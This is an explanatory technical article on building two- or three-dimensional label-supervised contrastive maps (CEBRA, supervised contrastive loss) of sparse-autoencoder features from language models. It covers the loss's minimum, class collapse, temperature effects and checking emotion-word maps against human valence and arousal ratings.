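# Label-supervised contrastive embeddings of neural network features, and how they are checked against outside measurements

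## What is being mapped, and why use labels to draw the map?

A label-supervised contrastive embedding is a map of a neural network's internal responses to a set of inputs. Researchers feed the network inputs, such as words, and record its internal response to each one as a long list of numbers. They also label each input, for example with the emotion a word belongs to. Then they train a second, much smaller network, the encoder, to turn each list into a position in two or three dimensions. Training reduces the contrastive loss, a score that falls as inputs with the same label move closer together and inputs with different labels move apart. The resulting positions are the embedding, which has few enough dimensions to plot.

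*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to emotion words in two language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The labels are 26 categories such as joy, fear and nostalgia. The paper then compares the words' positions with ratings that people gave the same words in separate studies.

### From neurons to features

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer it holds a vector of numbers for each token. These vectors are the network's internal activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies small models including Pythia-70M, in which the main vector passed from layer to layer has 512 entries. In the larger Pythia-410M, that vector has 1,024 entries.

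Such activity is usually hard to interpret one neuron at a time, because most neurons in modern language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a mixture of unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so its activity reveals little about the model's input. Some neurons do have a single meaning, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they can exist in the same layer as neurons with many. One response to polysemantic neurons is to keep the neuron as the unit and write a description with several parts, which is roughly the approach of *NeuronScope* (2026). The more common response is to look for better units.

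The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, and a model probably needs to represent far more concepts than that. It can do so if the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of the others, but this is tolerable as long as only a few concepts are present at once. Each neuron takes part in many directions, so it appears to respond to a mixture of concepts. Cunningham and colleagues treat superposition as a hypothesis, and it motivates their method.

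A feature, then, is a direction in the network's internal activity that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, and its activation is how strongly an input triggers it. To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a few active features out of many thousands and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe a public collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. In slightly adapted notation, the encode and decode steps are:

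z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the model's vector for one token, z is the feature vector and x̂ is the attempted reconstruction of x. The feature vector lists the activations of all the features and is mostly zeros. It is much longer than x: the narrowest SAEs in Gemma Scope have 16,384 features and the widest about a million. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature. The function σ, called JumpReLU in these SAEs, leaves a number alone if it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature and otherwise sets it to zero. Training adjusts the matrices, the thresholds and the offsets b_enc and b_dec to make this quantity small:

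‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of nonzero entries in z times a penalty λ, so each feature the SAE uses adds λ to the loss.

A made-up example with two dimensions and four features shows the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and sparsity. The feature directions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the encode step multiplies x by each of them, both offsets are zero, and every threshold is 0.5. For x = (3, −0.2), the four products are 3, −0.2, −3 and 0.2. Only the first passes its threshold, so z = (3, 0, 0, 0) and x̂ = (3, 0). The squared error is 0.04, and the penalty of λ = 0.1 for one active feature brings the total to 0.14. Activating the fourth feature as well would make the reconstruction exact but raise the total to 0.2. For x = (−1, 2), the products are −1, 2, 1 and −2, so z = (0, 2, 1, 0) and the reconstruction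 is exact. The two inputs have no active features in common.

Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" and reserve "feature" for whatever conceptual units the language model really has, while most of the literature uses "feature" for both. Wu and colleagues omit b_dec from the decode equation, which makes no difference to a map built from z alone. The first half of an SAE is often called the "encoder" too, but it is separate from the small network that draws the map. An SAE produces one feature vector per token, so mapping a longer input requires choosing one token's vector or combining several.

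Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, with separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. Cunningham and colleagues measured how readable such features are. They had one language model write a description of a feature from sample texts, then use the description to predict the feature's activation on other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activation. On average, SAE features scored higher than neurons, random directions and two older statistical decompositions, though the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. Scores also varied widely between features, with the first five in one dictionary ranging from −0.11 to 0.57. One of the more readable features activates on apostrophes, and deleting it from the model's activity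 mainly lowers the probability the model assigns to an "s" coming next.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 SAE studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), raises two cautions about feature vectors that also apply to any map made from them. First, a zero in the vector does not mean that the information is missing. An SAE may split one concept across several features, or a specialised feature may activate in place of a broader one in some cases, so two words for fear need not share a "fear" feature. Second, a feature can predict the sentiment of a text, and researchers can even use it to change the model's output, although the model may not rely on that feature to judge sentiment. A map of feature vectors can therefore show what someone could read from the model's activity, which is a weaker finding than how the model works.

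### Maps of inputs and maps of features

Stacking the feature vectors of many inputs gives a large table, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. People map both the rows and the columns, and the two kinds of map look much alike.

Label-supervised contrastive embeddings of SAE activations are maps of inputs, in which each point is a word or a sentence placed according to the features it activates. Other maps show the SAE's features themselves, each placed according to some property of the feature. *Llama Scope* (2024), which covers SAEs for a Llama model, includes a small map of features. It starts from a feature that activates on historical events harmful to humanity, gathers the features with the most similar decoder directions from three SAEs, and plots 36 of them together. All of them concern wars, pandemics, natural disasters and the like, although the paper warns that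 similarity of direction does not directly measure similarity of meaning.

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, mapped all 36,864 features of an SAE for SmolLM2, a small open model, without using the features' directions. For each feature, they collected the 16 contexts that activated it most and had another language model write a short explanation. They then placed the features by the similarity of their explanations, so two features with similar explanations are near each other on the map even if no input activates both.

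The distinction between a map of inputs and a map of features matters most when checking a map against human ratings. People have rated words for qualities such as pleasantness, but nobody has rated individual features. A map of inputs can therefore be compared with the ratings directly, while a map of features first needs a step that connects features to words. Even if fear-related features cluster tightly on a map of features, "terror" and "panic" may not sit together on a map of words.

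### Getting down to two or three dimensions

A row with thousands of columns is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Dimensionality reduction replaces such points with points in far fewer dimensions while keeping some chosen property of the data. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) stress in their review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, that some information is nearly always lost. Methods differ mainly in what they lose. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the points onto the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. t-SNE arranges the points so that close neighbours in the original space remain neighbours on the map, but it is not designed to reproduce the larger distances. UMAP is also designed to keep neighbours together, but it pulls them towards each other more strongly, which gives more compact clusters.

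In their standard form, none of the three methods uses labels. Each keeps the differences that are largest by its own criterion, and these may have little to do with the question at hand. There may also be too many of them to show in two dimensions. When de Bodt and colleagues applied PCA to 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model, the two leading directions accounted for 6.6% of the variation. For single words, the main differences in a model's activity might reflect grammar, spelling or how common the word is, so someone interested in emotion could end up with an accurate map of parts of speech instead.

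### What labels add, and the problem they create

Labels let the researcher specify which of thousands of differences the map should keep. The idea is old. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, looks for a projection that puts the averages of the labelled groups far apart while keeping each group compact. According to de Bodt and colleagues, people were plotting its results in two dimensions before they did so with PCA.

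Rhodes, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Visualization for Data Exploration*, mapped passengers of the *Titanic*, with survival as the label. They trained many decision trees to predict who survived, and counted two passengers as similar if many of the trees sorted them into the same final group. Details that do not help to predict survival hardly affect this similarity, so passengers who differ in many of them can still be neighbours on the map. Sex and ticket class mattered most. Women from first and second class, mostly survivors, are on one side of the map, and men from second and third class, most of whom died, are on the other. A small cluster between them contains boys from second class, all of whom survived. The map shows these smaller groups even though the label recorded only whether each passenger survived.

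Wu and colleagues used emotion labels for the same purpose, to preserve emotion-related information when reducing thousands of dimensions to three.

A map drawn to separate the labels will look separated, and this is almost guaranteed when the feature vectors are long. If no input's feature vector is a weighted sum of the others, which is possible whenever there are at least as many features as inputs, then some linear projection sends every input exactly to a point chosen for its label. This is true for any labels, even random ones. A neural network has still more freedom because it can also transform the features nonlinearly. Distinct clusters on the training inputs are therefore very weak evidence that the model's features are organised by emotion.

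Even where the groups are real, the map can exaggerate the gaps between them. Rhodes and colleagues object that many supervised methods risk this by using the labels directly in the loss, and they used decision trees partly to avoid it. The objection also applies to label-supervised contrastive methods, because the labels decide which pairs of inputs training pulls together. De Bodt and colleagues argue more generally that separating predefined classes and preserving the structure of the data are different goals, which can conflict when the labels do not drive the most prominent structure. They advise treating a visible pattern in any map as a hypothesis and testing it independently.

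One such test needs an external measure, which is a measurement of the same inputs made independently of the network and not used to train the map. Psychologists have two standard measures for emotion words, valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant people rate a word or feeling. Arousal is how activating they rate it, from relaxed to agitated. Calmness and excitement are both pleasant but far apart in arousal. Sadness and anger are both unpleasant and differ in much the same way.

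A category label contains neither number. The labels also don't place joy any closer to excitement than to fear, so if joy and excitement end up on one side of the map and fear on the other, the training did not directly require it. But the ratings are still related to the labels. Words that people associate with joy are mostly pleasant and words they associate with fear mostly are not, so a map that only sorts the words by category may already match the ratings to some degree.

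## How does a contrastive method turn labels into positions?

Wu and colleagues made their maps with CEBRA, a method from neuroscience. Schneider, Lee and Mathis introduced it in a preprint, *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (2022), and gave a fuller account in *Nature* (2023). In one of their datasets, rats ran back and forth along a 1.6-metre track while electrodes recorded between 48 and 120 neurons in each animal's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. Each row of the data table holds the neurons' activity over 25 milliseconds and is labelled with the rat's position and running direction. An emotion map uses SAE features instead of neurons, words instead of time intervals, and emotion categories instead of positions on the track.

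### One training step

The encoder starts with random weights, so its first map is meaningless. Training then repeats four operations:

1. Draw a reference input at random. Draw a positive, which is an input with the same label, and a set of negatives from the whole dataset.
2. Pass the feature vectors of all these inputs through the encoder to get their positions.
3. Measure how similar the reference's position is to the positive's and to each negative's, and combine these similarities into the loss.
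4. Change the encoder's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Each step handles a batch of references. Schneider and colleagues mostly used batches of 512, and all the references in a batch share the same 512 negatives. One step therefore compares 512 reference-positive pairs and 512 × 512 = 262,144 reference-negative pairs. The software runs 10,000 steps by default, and Wu and colleagues ran 50,000.

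The labels are used only to decide which inputs form pairs. The encoder never receives them as input, so once trained, it can assign a position to a new input whose label is unknown.

The encoder can be simple. For data in which each row stands alone, Schneider and colleagues used four layers. The first two have 32 hidden units each by default, the third has half as many, and the last outputs the position. In most of their analyses, a final operation rescales the position to length 1. A three-dimensional map of this kind is therefore the surface of a sphere, and the similarity of two positions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for identical positions, 0 for positions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Rotating the whole map changes neither the angles nor the loss, so the three axes have no meaning of their own.

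### The loss

CEBRA's contrastive loss, a form of InfoNCE, is:

E[ −ψ(x, y₊) + log Σᵢ exp ψ(x, yᵢ) ]

ψ(x, y) = sim(f(x), f(y)) / τ

Here x is the feature vector of the reference, y₊ that of the positive, and y₁ to yₙ those of the n negatives. The encoder f turns each vector into a position, sim is the similarity of two positions, and τ is the temperature. E means an average over many random draws of references, positives and negatives. The first term falls as the reference and its positive become more similar, and the second rises as the reference becomes more similar to the negatives.

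Suppose the temperature is 0.5 and there are two negatives. The reference has a cosine of 0.8 to its positive and cosines of 0.1 and −0.5 to the negatives. Dividing by the temperature gives ψ values of 1.6, 0.2 and −1. The second term of the loss is log(e^0.2 + e^−1) = log(1.221 + 0.368) = 0.46, so the loss is −1.6 + 0.46, or about −1.14. If training moves the positive to the reference's position and the negatives don't move, the first term becomes −2 and the loss falls to about −1.54.

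CEBRA's InfoNCE loss can fall below zero because its sum covers only the negative samples. The more common form of InfoNCE also includes the positive sample in the sum. This makes the loss the negative logarithm of the probability of picking the positive from among all the samples, so it can't be negative.

Lowering the temperature concentrates training on the negatives that are hardest to tell apart from the reference. Each negative pushes the reference away in proportion to its share of the sum of exponentials. In the example, the negative at 0.1 has 77% of the sum and the one at −0.5 has 23%. At a temperature of 1, the shares would be 65% and 35%. At 0.1, the nearer negative would have more than 99%, and the encoder would learn almost nothing from the other one.

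The temperature also changes how the map looks, and the CEBRA documentation describes it as the setting with the largest visual effect. Values around 0.1 spread the points out, and values above 1 concentrate them. The default is 1.0, while iTuna, a package for checking whether repeated runs agree, uses 1.12 in its CEBRA tutorial. Two maps of the same data can therefore differ in how tightly the points cluster because of the temperature alone. In describing their CEBRA training, Wu and colleagues give the number of dimensions and steps but not the temperature or batch size, so the tightness of their clusters is hard to interpret.

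### Drawing the pairs

With category labels, CEBRA picks the positive at random from the inputs that share the reference's label. If the reference is "dread", labelled fear, every other fear word is equally likely to be the positive, whether or not it is close in meaning.

The method draws negatives from the whole dataset, so some of them share the reference's label. With 26 equally large categories and 512 negatives, about 20 do, and training pushes the reference away from them while pulling it towards the positive. The net effect is still to pull points with the same label together, because every positive shares the reference's label and only about one in 26 negatives does.

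A continuous label, such as a position on a track, needs another rule, because two inputs rarely have exactly the same value. CEBRA's usual rule is to sample a difference and then take the nearest match. For the rat recordings, the software first lists how much the rat's position changed over every interval of ten time steps (a quarter of a second). If the reference is a moment when the rat was at 0.60 metres and running right, the software draws one of the listed changes at random, perhaps +0.05 metres, and adds it to get 0.65. The positive is the moment when the rat was closest to 0.65 metres. If running direction is also part of the label, the software considers only moments when the rat was running right. The chosen moment may come from a different lap, minutes earlier or later.

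Users can also draw the target value from a bell curve of fixed width around the reference's label, instead of using the list of differences. A label can contain many numbers. For mice watching a film, Schneider and colleagues labelled each moment with a long vector of visual features that another neural network had computed from the frame on screen.

All of these are versions of CEBRA-Behaviour, the label-supervised mode. CEBRA-Time uses no labels. Its positive is the input recorded a fixed interval after the reference, on the assumption that what the brain represents changes gradually. The hybrid mode trains one encoder on both losses together. In the rat example, Schneider and colleagues gave the hybrid map five dimensions. Position and time together shaped the first three, and time alone shaped the other two, so those two could capture changes in neural activity that the rat's position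 did not explain.

Pair sampling can also remove information. Suppose the recordings come from four animals, and the researcher wants a map in which a point's position does not depend on which animal it came from. If the software draws both positives and negatives evenly across the four animals, knowing the animal does not help to tell a positive from a negative, so keeping that information does not reduce the training loss. The same method could in principle remove part of speech from a map of words, if the software drew both positives and negatives evenly across nouns, verbs and adjectives.

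### Many positives at once

CEBRA compares each reference with one positive per draw. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used every available positive at the same time. They were training image classifiers, and their loss for reference i is:

−(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

Each z is a position vector of length 1, so zᵢ·zₚ is the cosine of the angle between zᵢ and zₚ. P(i) is the set of other inputs in the batch with the same label as i, and |P(i)| is the size of that set. The outer sum runs over P(i), and the sum in the denominator runs over every input in the batch other than i, regardless of label.

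This formula takes the logarithm for each positive and then averages the results. The alternative is to average first and then take the logarithm. Khosla and colleagues compared the two on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A network trained with the average outside the logarithm reached 78.7% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for the average inside.

For example, a reference might have two positives, a close one with a cosine of 0.9 and a far one with a cosine of −0.2, and two negatives with cosines of 0.1 and −0.5. With the temperature again at 0.5, the far positive contributes 8% of the sum of exponentials in the denominator. In both versions, training pulls the reference towards a positive with a force proportional to the gap between a target share and the positive's actual share. With the average outside, the target is the same for every positive, here 50%, so the far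 positive's gap is 42 percentage points. With the average inside, the target is the positive's share among the positives alone, here 10%, so the gap is about 2 points. The far positive therefore pulls about 22 times more strongly with the average outside.

*Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) expresses the difference as a condition on distances. When the average over positives is inside the logarithm, only one positive has to be closer to the reference than all the negatives. A category could then remain in several separate clumps on a map, since each word would need only one close neighbour with the same label. When the average is outside, training pulls the whole category together, which also contributes to class collapse, the tendency of inputs with the same label to end up at a single point. The version with the average outside has become standard, and *Probabilistic Variational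 Contrastive Learning* (2025) still states the supervised loss in that form.

With category labels, CEBRA also pulls towards near and far positives with equal weight, when averaged over many draws. It draws one positive at a time, and each draw adds its own −ψ(x, y₊) to the loss. Schneider and colleagues call their method "conceptually similar" to supervised contrastive learning when the labels are categories.

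The two methods differ in which layer they use after training. Khosla and colleagues computed the loss on a 128-number output, then discarded the part of the network that produced it and used the 2,048-number layer before that part for classification. The loss shapes this layer only indirectly. CEBRA computes the loss on the same positions it shows in the map, so any distortion that lowers the loss is directly visible there.

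### What minimises the loss

The loss has an exact minimum, and it depends only on how the software draws the pairs. Let p(y|x) be the probability of drawing y as a positive for reference x, and q(y|x) the probability of drawing it as a negative. With many negatives, the loss is lowest when

ψ(x, y) = log [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ] + C(x)

where C(x) can be any number that depends only on the reference. At the optimum, then, the similarity of two inputs reflects how much more often they occur as a positive pair than as a negative one. The supplement to *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* proves this using the calculus of variations, but there is a shorter route.

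For a fixed reference x, let Z be the average of exp ψ(x, y) over the negatives. Subtracting log n from the loss turns the sum over n negatives into an average, so with many negatives what remains is log Z minus the average of ψ over the positives. Now define g(y) = q(y|x) exp ψ(x, y) / Z. This adds up to 1 over all y, so it is a probability distribution too. Solving for ψ gives ψ = log(g/q) + log Z, and substituting this into the loss cancels log Z and leaves:

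loss − log n = −KL(p‖q) + KL(p‖g)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over draws from p, and it is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The sampling rule fixes both p and q, so the encoder can't change KL(p‖q) and can lower the loss only by reducing KL(p‖g). That term reaches zero when g equals p, which happens exactly when ψ has the form given above. The loss is then at its minimum, the average of −KL(p‖q) over the references.

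For a continuous label, the ratio p/q falls gradually as the labels of two inputs move apart, so the ideal map also changes gradually. The supplement shows that if the data determine the label, and the similarity measure suits the way the software draws positives, the map that minimizes the loss reproduces the label up to stretching, shifting and rotation. A map trained on valence ratings should therefore show a valence gradient, so finding one would not be a new discovery.

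For category labels, the ratio has only two values. Suppose N inputs fall into K equally large categories. A positive comes from the N/K inputs in the reference's category, so each of them has probability K/N and every other input has probability zero. A negative comes from all N inputs, each with probability 1/N. The ratio is therefore K for two inputs in the same category and zero for two in different categories, and its logarithm is log K in the first case and minus infinity in the second.

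The ideal similarity is thus the same for every pair of different categories, but no real map can achieve this. Cosine similarity cannot go below −1, and a sphere in three dimensions can hold at most four equidistant points, while the emotion map has 26 categories. Some categories therefore have to be closer together than others. Which ones are closer depends on how easily the encoder can separate the categories' feature vectors, on the random starting weights, and on the course of training.

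### The loss as a score

With K equal categories, every positive pair has the ratio K, so KL(p‖q), the average log ratio over positive pairs, is log K. The loss minus log n therefore cannot fall below −log K. For 26 categories, this floor is −3.26 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

An encoder that puts every input at the same position is at the other end of the scale. All its similarities equal the same value, c, so the loss is −c + log(n·e^c) = log n, and subtracting log n gives 0. The scale therefore runs from 0, where the map has not used the labels at all, down to the floor, where it has separated them perfectly. Schneider and colleagues measure goodness of fit by where a map falls on this scale. They trained maps of the rat recordings with different labels and found that the rat's position and running direction together fitted best, while shuffled labels ended at a considerably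 higher loss.

The current software flips the sign so that higher scores are better, and CEBRA's *Metrics* page gives the unit as bits. The best possible score for 26 equal categories is then log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits.

The floor depends on the set of labels, which makes scores hard to compare across sets. Two equal categories, such as pleasant and unpleasant, have a floor of −0.69, so a mediocre map of 26 categories could score −0.8 and appear better than a perfect map of two. It is fairer to compare each score with its own floor. Unequal categories also move the floor, because the ratio p/q is smaller for inputs in a large category. In general, the floor is minus the entropy of the labels, which measures how unpredictable a randomly chosen input's label is. Wu and colleagues report an average of 290 English words per emotion, with a standard deviation of 196. With that much variation, the floor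 would be roughly −3.0 to −3.1, instead of the −3.26 for 26 equal categories.

The number of negatives also matters a little. With only a few, some draws contain no input from the reference's own category, and the score can fall below the supposed floor. The shift is only about 0.02 with 512 negatives and 26 equally sized categories.

The temperature has a much larger effect. When similarity is a cosine, ψ for the positive is at most 1/τ. The negatives' term cannot average less than zero, because references and negatives come from the same pool of inputs. The score therefore cannot fall below −1/τ, which is −1 at CEBRA's default temperature. On a sphere in three dimensions, the limit is tighter. With each category at its own point and the points evenly spread, the score is about −0.84 at a temperature of 1, a quarter of the way to the floor of −3.26, and about −3.0 at a temperature of 0.1.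 A score far from the floor may therefore reflect the temperature and the number of dimensions rather than a poor match between labels and features, so scores are comparable only when these settings are the same.

A good score on the training inputs is also weaker evidence than the scale suggests. According to the CEBRA documentation, users can rule out labels that are not present in the data because the embedding will collapse. The theory supports this for unlimited data, but with a limited dataset, a flexible encoder can lower the loss by memorising even random labels. In *How to test for*, a GitHub issue about overfitting in CEBRA, the user jgraving reported a low loss and high decoding accuracy even after shuffling the neural data. Scoring the encoder on inputs held out of training avoids this problem, because memorised pairings do not help with new inputs. An encoder that has memorised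 random labels can even score worse than 0 on new inputs, because it confidently puts unrelated words in the wrong places.

### From brain recordings to lists of words

Schneider and colleagues designed CEBRA for time series, although according to its documentation it also works on other data. A list of words has no time order, but with category labels this does not affect the loss, because the sampling rule uses only the labels. Several other parts of the method do rely on order.

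Applied to a table of words, CEBRA-Time would treat words in nearby rows as positives. If the table is alphabetical, the map would partly reflect spelling. If the table lists all the joy words, then all the fear words and so on, the map would tend to separate the emotions even without supplied labels, because the row order contains the same information. This could happen by accident, because according to the documentation, the software falls back on time-based pairs if the type of label does not match the chosen sampling option. Shuffling the rows before training prevents their original order from affecting the map.

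The documentation advises users to first use CEBRA-Time to look for structure without labels, then test which labels account for it. Neither CEBRA-Time nor the hybrid mode is available for words, so a map without labels has to come from another method, such as PCA or UMAP.

An encoder that takes in one row at a time, as the software's default does, suits a table of words. For most of the brain recordings, Schneider and colleagues used encoders that take in ten consecutive rows at once, which helps when neighbouring rows are successive moments of one movement. With words, such an encoder would blend each word with whichever words happened to be next to it in the table.

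For continuous labels, the usual sampling rule can fail when the rows are in no meaningful order. The rule draws a difference from the list of label changes between one row and a later one, and uses it to choose the positive. A rat moves only a short way in a quarter of a second, so the differences are small and the positive is close to the reference. In a shuffled table of words, however, the valence ratings of two rows differ as much as those of any two random words. Positives would then often be very unlike their references, and the labels would have little influence on the map. The bell-curve rule avoids this because the researcher sets its width directly.

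Tables of feature vectors also have far more columns relative to their rows than brain recordings do. A rat's recording has at most 120 columns and a row for every 25 milliseconds of running. Wu and colleagues' English table for Gemma has 9,215 words and 8,249 features, and the Llama table has 13,107 features for the same number of words. With the default 32 hidden units, the encoder's first layer alone would have about 264,000 weights for Gemma, or 29 per word, which gives the encoder ample capacity to memorise the training data.

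Sparsity makes memorising even easier. The first layer multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's weights and adds up the results. A feature that is zero for a word contributes nothing, and its weights receive no correction from that word. The encoder therefore learns a rare feature's weights from only a few words. If a feature activates on a single training word, the encoder can use it to move that word to the right part of the map without learning anything that applies to other words. If a feature never activates in training, its weights keep their random starting values, and a new word that activates it will get a partly arbitrary position.

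Wu and colleagues' selection of features prevents the last of these problems. For each emotion, they took the ten associated words whose feature vectors were most similar to that of the emotion's name, and kept only the features that at least one of those words activated. These words are also used in training, so every feature in the table activates on at least one training word, though possibly only one.

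## What does such a map preserve, and what does it distort?

With category labels, the loss depends on how much closer inputs are to others in their own category than to inputs in general. A reader may also see other patterns in the map, such as a difference between two words for fear, the distance from fear to anger, a dense patch or a ring. These patterns come from the encoder, the number of dimensions and the sampling as well as from the language model.

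### Label membership

Training directly targets category membership, but in three dimensions the temperature determines how strongly the loss penalizes maps that merge categories. Suppose 24 equally large categories share the 12 corners of a regular icosahedron, two at each corner. At a temperature of 1, this map has a loss of −0.839, within 0.0001 of the lowest possible on the sphere, so separating all 24 categories could barely lower it. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is −2.47 with shared corners and about −2.90 with 24 separate, evenly spread points.

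Overlapping clusters at CEBRA's default temperature of 1 are weak evidence that the features fail to distinguish two emotions, because the loss may not have penalized the overlap.

### Variation within a label

The density-ratio result implies that the ideal similarity to "dread" is the same for every fear word, including "dread" itself. Since "dread" has a cosine of 1 with itself, every other fear word must also have a cosine of 1 with it, which puts them all at one point. This effect is called class collapse. "Dread" is stronger than "unease", but that difference doesn't affect which words are paired, and preserving it does not lower the loss.

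Three dimensions are too few for 26 categories to have their ideal similarities, but collapsing each category to a single point still lowers the loss. In any map with equally large categories and many negatives, moving every word to the average position of its category never raises the loss, because the loss is built from logarithms of sums of exponentials minus linear terms, and the average value of such a function is never below its value at the average position. The new positions lie inside the sphere. If they are all equally far from the centre, moving them straight out to the surface lowers the loss further, because it widens the gap between a word's similarity to its own category and its similarity to the others. The argument doesn't cover averages at different distances from the centre.

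In *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021), Graf, Hofer and colleagues proved a stronger result for the loss of Khosla and colleagues, which is that it reaches its minimum if and only if each category sits at a single point and the points are all equally far apart. The proof assumes that the encoder can put any input anywhere, that the categories are equally large, and that there are at most h + 1 categories in h dimensions. In a simulation with three categories on a circle, the loss ended at 12.12016, against a theoretical minimum of 12.12015. An image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, reached 824.73, against a minimum of 824.49. Five times as much training brought it down to 824.52. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that categories also collapse to single points at the minimum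 of a loss that excludes inputs of the reference's own category from the negatives.

An encoder that collapses its training inputs does not necessarily collapse new ones. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied a linear encoder with a simpler contrastive loss, on balanced data with far more dimensions than examples. In their illustration, the label is cat or dog, and the animals also differ in whether they are fluffy. Every encoder that minimises the loss collapses the training inputs, but some still preserve fluffiness in new inputs, where a linear classifier can detect it almost perfectly. The loss-minimising encoder with the smallest weights loses fluffiness completely.

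Ordinary training seems to pass through a better stage before ending up with the second kind of encoder. In a simulation with a three-dimensional embedding, the four groups of new inputs were well separated after 45 passes through the data, but groups with the same label later merged. Xue and colleagues saw the same pattern in an image network trained on CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels. Its accuracy on the 100 finer categories rose for about 200 passes and then fell, while its accuracy on the broad labels did not fall. A map of emotion words could likewise separate strong fear words from mild ones early in training and lose the distinction later. Wu and colleagues trained for five times the software's default number of steps, which makes this more likely, though steps on a table of words are not directly comparable to passes through a set of images.

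Adding a label-free term to the loss can prevent collapse. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out how much is needed. They give the label-free loss a weight of α and the supervised loss a weight of 1 − α. When there is only one version of each input, the label-free loss just pushes all the inputs apart. With m categories of n inputs each, the best map keeps some variation within categories exactly when

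α > (mn − 1 + E) / (mn − n + nE), where E = exp( m / ((m − 1)τ) )

For 26 categories of 290 words, the threshold is about 0.93 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.004 at 0.1. CEBRA-Behaviour has no label-free term (α = 0), which in this theory always leads to collapse. The proof requires almost as many dimensions as there are inputs, so these thresholds are only a rough guide to a three-dimensional map. But in experiments on CIFAR-10, the measured variation matched the theory even with 128-dimensional embeddings and batches of 2,000 images.

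Keeping some variation also made the networks slightly more useful for other tasks. Lee and colleagues trained networks on 100 categories of photographs and tested them on 11 other image collections. Average accuracy was 68.0% with α = 0, 69.1% with α = 0.5 and 63.1% with α = 1. Xue and colleagues found a larger effect on the finer categories of CIFAR-100, where a mixed loss raised accuracy from 26% to 41%.

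In three dimensions, a label-free term might preserve the wrong variation. Xue and colleagues proved that, in their linear model, label-free training with too few dimensions can lose a feature completely if other features vary more between inputs. For words, the map might keep features related to spelling or frequency and still lose the strength of an emotion.

Clusters in real maps rarely collapse to single points, and a word's place within its cluster depends partly on how much its features resemble those of other categories. If "thrill" is labeled fear but shares many features with joy words, it may land on the side of the fear cluster nearest joy. That position would reflect the language model's features, and it might well agree with human ratings of pleasantness. The difference between "dread" and "unease" would remain on the map only if the features behind it also helped to separate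 fear from another category, or if the encoder had not finished removing it.

### Distances between labels

If there are enough dimensions and the categories are equally large, the loss is lowest when all the category points are equally far apart. This is the simplex arrangement. Two categories are at opposite points, three form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. For K categories, let μ₁ to μ_K be the category positions, each of length 1, with the same inner product c between every two of them and a sum of zero. Then

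0 = ‖μ₁ + … + μ_K‖² = K + K(K − 1)c

so c = −1/(K − 1). No arrangement has a lower average inner product, because the squared length on the left can never be negative.

The simplex needs K − 1 dimensions. Suppose that some weighted sum a₁μ₁ + … + a_Kμ_K is zero. Taking its inner product with μⱼ gives aⱼ(1 − c) = −c(a₁ + … + a_K). The right-hand side is the same for every j, so all the weights are equal. Leaving out one position sets its weight to zero, so the other weights must also be zero. Any K − 1 of the positions are therefore linearly independent and span K − 1 dimensions. For 26 categories, the inner product is −0.04, an angle of about 92 degrees, and the simplex needs 25 dimensions.

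In a map that reached the simplex, joy would be exactly as far from excitement as from fear, so the map would contain no information about which emotions are alike. Only a map that falls short of the simplex can show similarity between categories. A map may fall short because the categories are unequal in size or because training is incomplete. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard classifier training does not enforce the arrangement in practice. A three-dimensional map of 26 emotions falls short mainly because three dimensions cannot hold 26 equally distant points.

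If 26 categories are placed as points on a sphere, at least two of them must be within 43 degrees of each other, however evenly they are spread. Connecting neighbouring points with lines that divide the surface into triangles takes 72 lines, but there are 325 pairs of points. Each category therefore has five or six immediate neighbours, and most pairs of categories cannot be neighbours even if their features are similar.

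Nobody has a general formula for the best arrangement. Graf and colleagues compare the task to the Thomson problem of spreading equal electric charges over a sphere, and they list exact solutions only for 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 charges. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) solves a closely related problem for classifiers at very low temperatures, with up to twice as many categories as dimensions, or up to six categories in three dimensions.

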